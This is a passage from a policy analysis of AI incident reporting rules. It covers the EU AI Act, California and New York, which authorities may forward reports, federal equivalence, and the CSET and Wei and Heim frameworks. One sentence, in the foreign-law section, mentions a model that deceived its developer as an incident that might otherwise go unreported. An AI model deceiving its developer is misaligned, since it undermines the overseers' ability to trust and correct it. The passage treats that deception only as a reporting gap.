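Some AI incidents will reach the entry points anyway. When an AI system causes a power cut, the grid operator may have to report it under NIS2. If the NIS2 form had fields for AI involvement and the system's name, the cybersecurity authority could pass such reports to the AI authority. This would be especially useful if the final guidance on Article 73 exempts makers of infrastructure AI from reporting disruptions.

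### Who may pass a report on

Even with identical forms, the authorities could not always exchange them.

| Holder of the report | May send it to | Across the Atlantic? |
|---|---|---|
| California's Cal OES | The Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Probably not, because the list includes no foreign authority |
| New York's DIGIT | "Other governmental entities" | Probably |
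| AI Office and national authorities in the EU | Regulators outside the EU that have a suitable confidentiality arrangement with it | Only under such an arrangement |

The EU rule comes from Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects trade secrets and other confidential information. The article refers to regulators of other countries, and it is unclear whether a US state's office would qualify as one.

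The California text, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, doesn't specify whether "appropriate state agencies" includes those of other states. If it means only California's own, DIGIT could send reports to Cal OES, but Cal OES could not send its reports directly to DIGIT. Cal OES could send them to the federal government, which might pass them on to DIGIT, but that would be slow for an urgent warning.

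The simplest solution is for the company to send its report to every authority. The incident provisions don't prevent this. FIRE has a field that lists all the recipients of a report and another that lists the recipients of earlier ones, so each authority knows whom it can discuss the incident with. If an authority forwards the report, it adds its own name and the new recipient's. The FSB also wants authorities to be able to tell the company when they forward a report. The law published by the New York State Senate does not require DIGIT to tell the developer when it does so.

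### Federal reports can count, foreign ones can't

California and New York can accept compliance with federal rules in place of their own reporting duty. The state office must first adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal text's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The text must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require reports to the state. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the federal standards then complies with the state duty as long as it meets them, and it breaks state law if it doesn't.

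A developer that had chosen this route would therefore violate California or New York law by ignoring federal reporting guidance, even if the guidance was voluntary. However, the two states might not accept the same guidance. For example, a federal limit of ten days would be stricter than California's 15 days but much looser than New York's 72 hours.

New York requires developers that use this route to send DIGIT a copy of each federal report at the same time. California has no such requirement, so if Cal OES accepts a federal rule, it could stop receiving reports directly from developers and have to get them from the federal government.

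Neither state can designate a foreign law. A developer that has sent the AI Office a detailed report within five days must still send California the four items it requires. The EU makes no exception for foreign laws either, because Article 73(9) covers only equivalent duties under other EU laws.

If California treated compliance with EU law as fully equivalent to compliance with its own, nobody might have to report a model that deceived its developer without hurting anyone. A state would be safer keeping its own definition and deadline and accepting the EU form as the report, with the reasons and the answer on internal use added. Cal OES and DIGIT could probably allow this now, since a report with those additions would contain all four items.

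### Common content and different purposes

In January 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed common content for mandatory incident reports. The key components include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. CSET based them on reporting in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. It wants governments, developers and researchers to use them widely and consistently.

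CSET's components are a good checklist for the fields all the forms should share, but CSET deliberately kept them general, so two authorities could both include "severity of harm" and still define it differently. CSET also recommends an independent agency to investigate facts that may not be apparent when the company reports. In the hospital case, such an agency could obtain the logs and the model's version, which converting the New York report could not supply.

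Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, set out seven choices in designing a reporting system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is mandatory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards. They compare these choices across nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides. They don't propose fields or cover the operational details of reporting.

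Wei and Heim's findings support the main objection to a common format, that forms with different purposes should differ. They distinguish between two goals, learning from past incidents and holding companies accountable for them. Systems that do both are rare, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. A company may volunteer an embarrassing near miss to an office that only studies incidents, but not to one that can fine the company. Wei and Heim suggest that governments with both goals may need separate systems.

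The objection is right about who should receive a report and which extra questions it should contain. California's rules are meant to find signs of disaster, while the EU's high-risk rules are meant to find faulty products, so they need different extra questions. The objection does much less to justify the differences in basic facts, because both authorities need to know which model failed and when the company noticed, whatever they intend to do about it.

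Aviation shows that separate reporting systems can contribute to one database. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, such as pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reaching the agency's systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that also came from other sources. Officials can combine reports this way only if they can tell when two describe the same collision.

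A common format would make reports easier to forward, which creates a new risk that a voluntary account of a near miss will reach an office that can punish the company. Removing the company's name would help only a little, because so few companies train frontier models that readers could often guess which one filed the report. A better safeguard would be to record on each voluntary report who may receive it, and to make that restriction legally binding.

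The shared core would not require a new law in the EU, California or New York. The Commission can revise both of its templates, DIGIT can add fields by rule, and Cal OES can at least add questions to its portal. The best fields to add first are the company's incident number and the name and version of the underlying model. These would let officials connect reports about the same incident or the same model.
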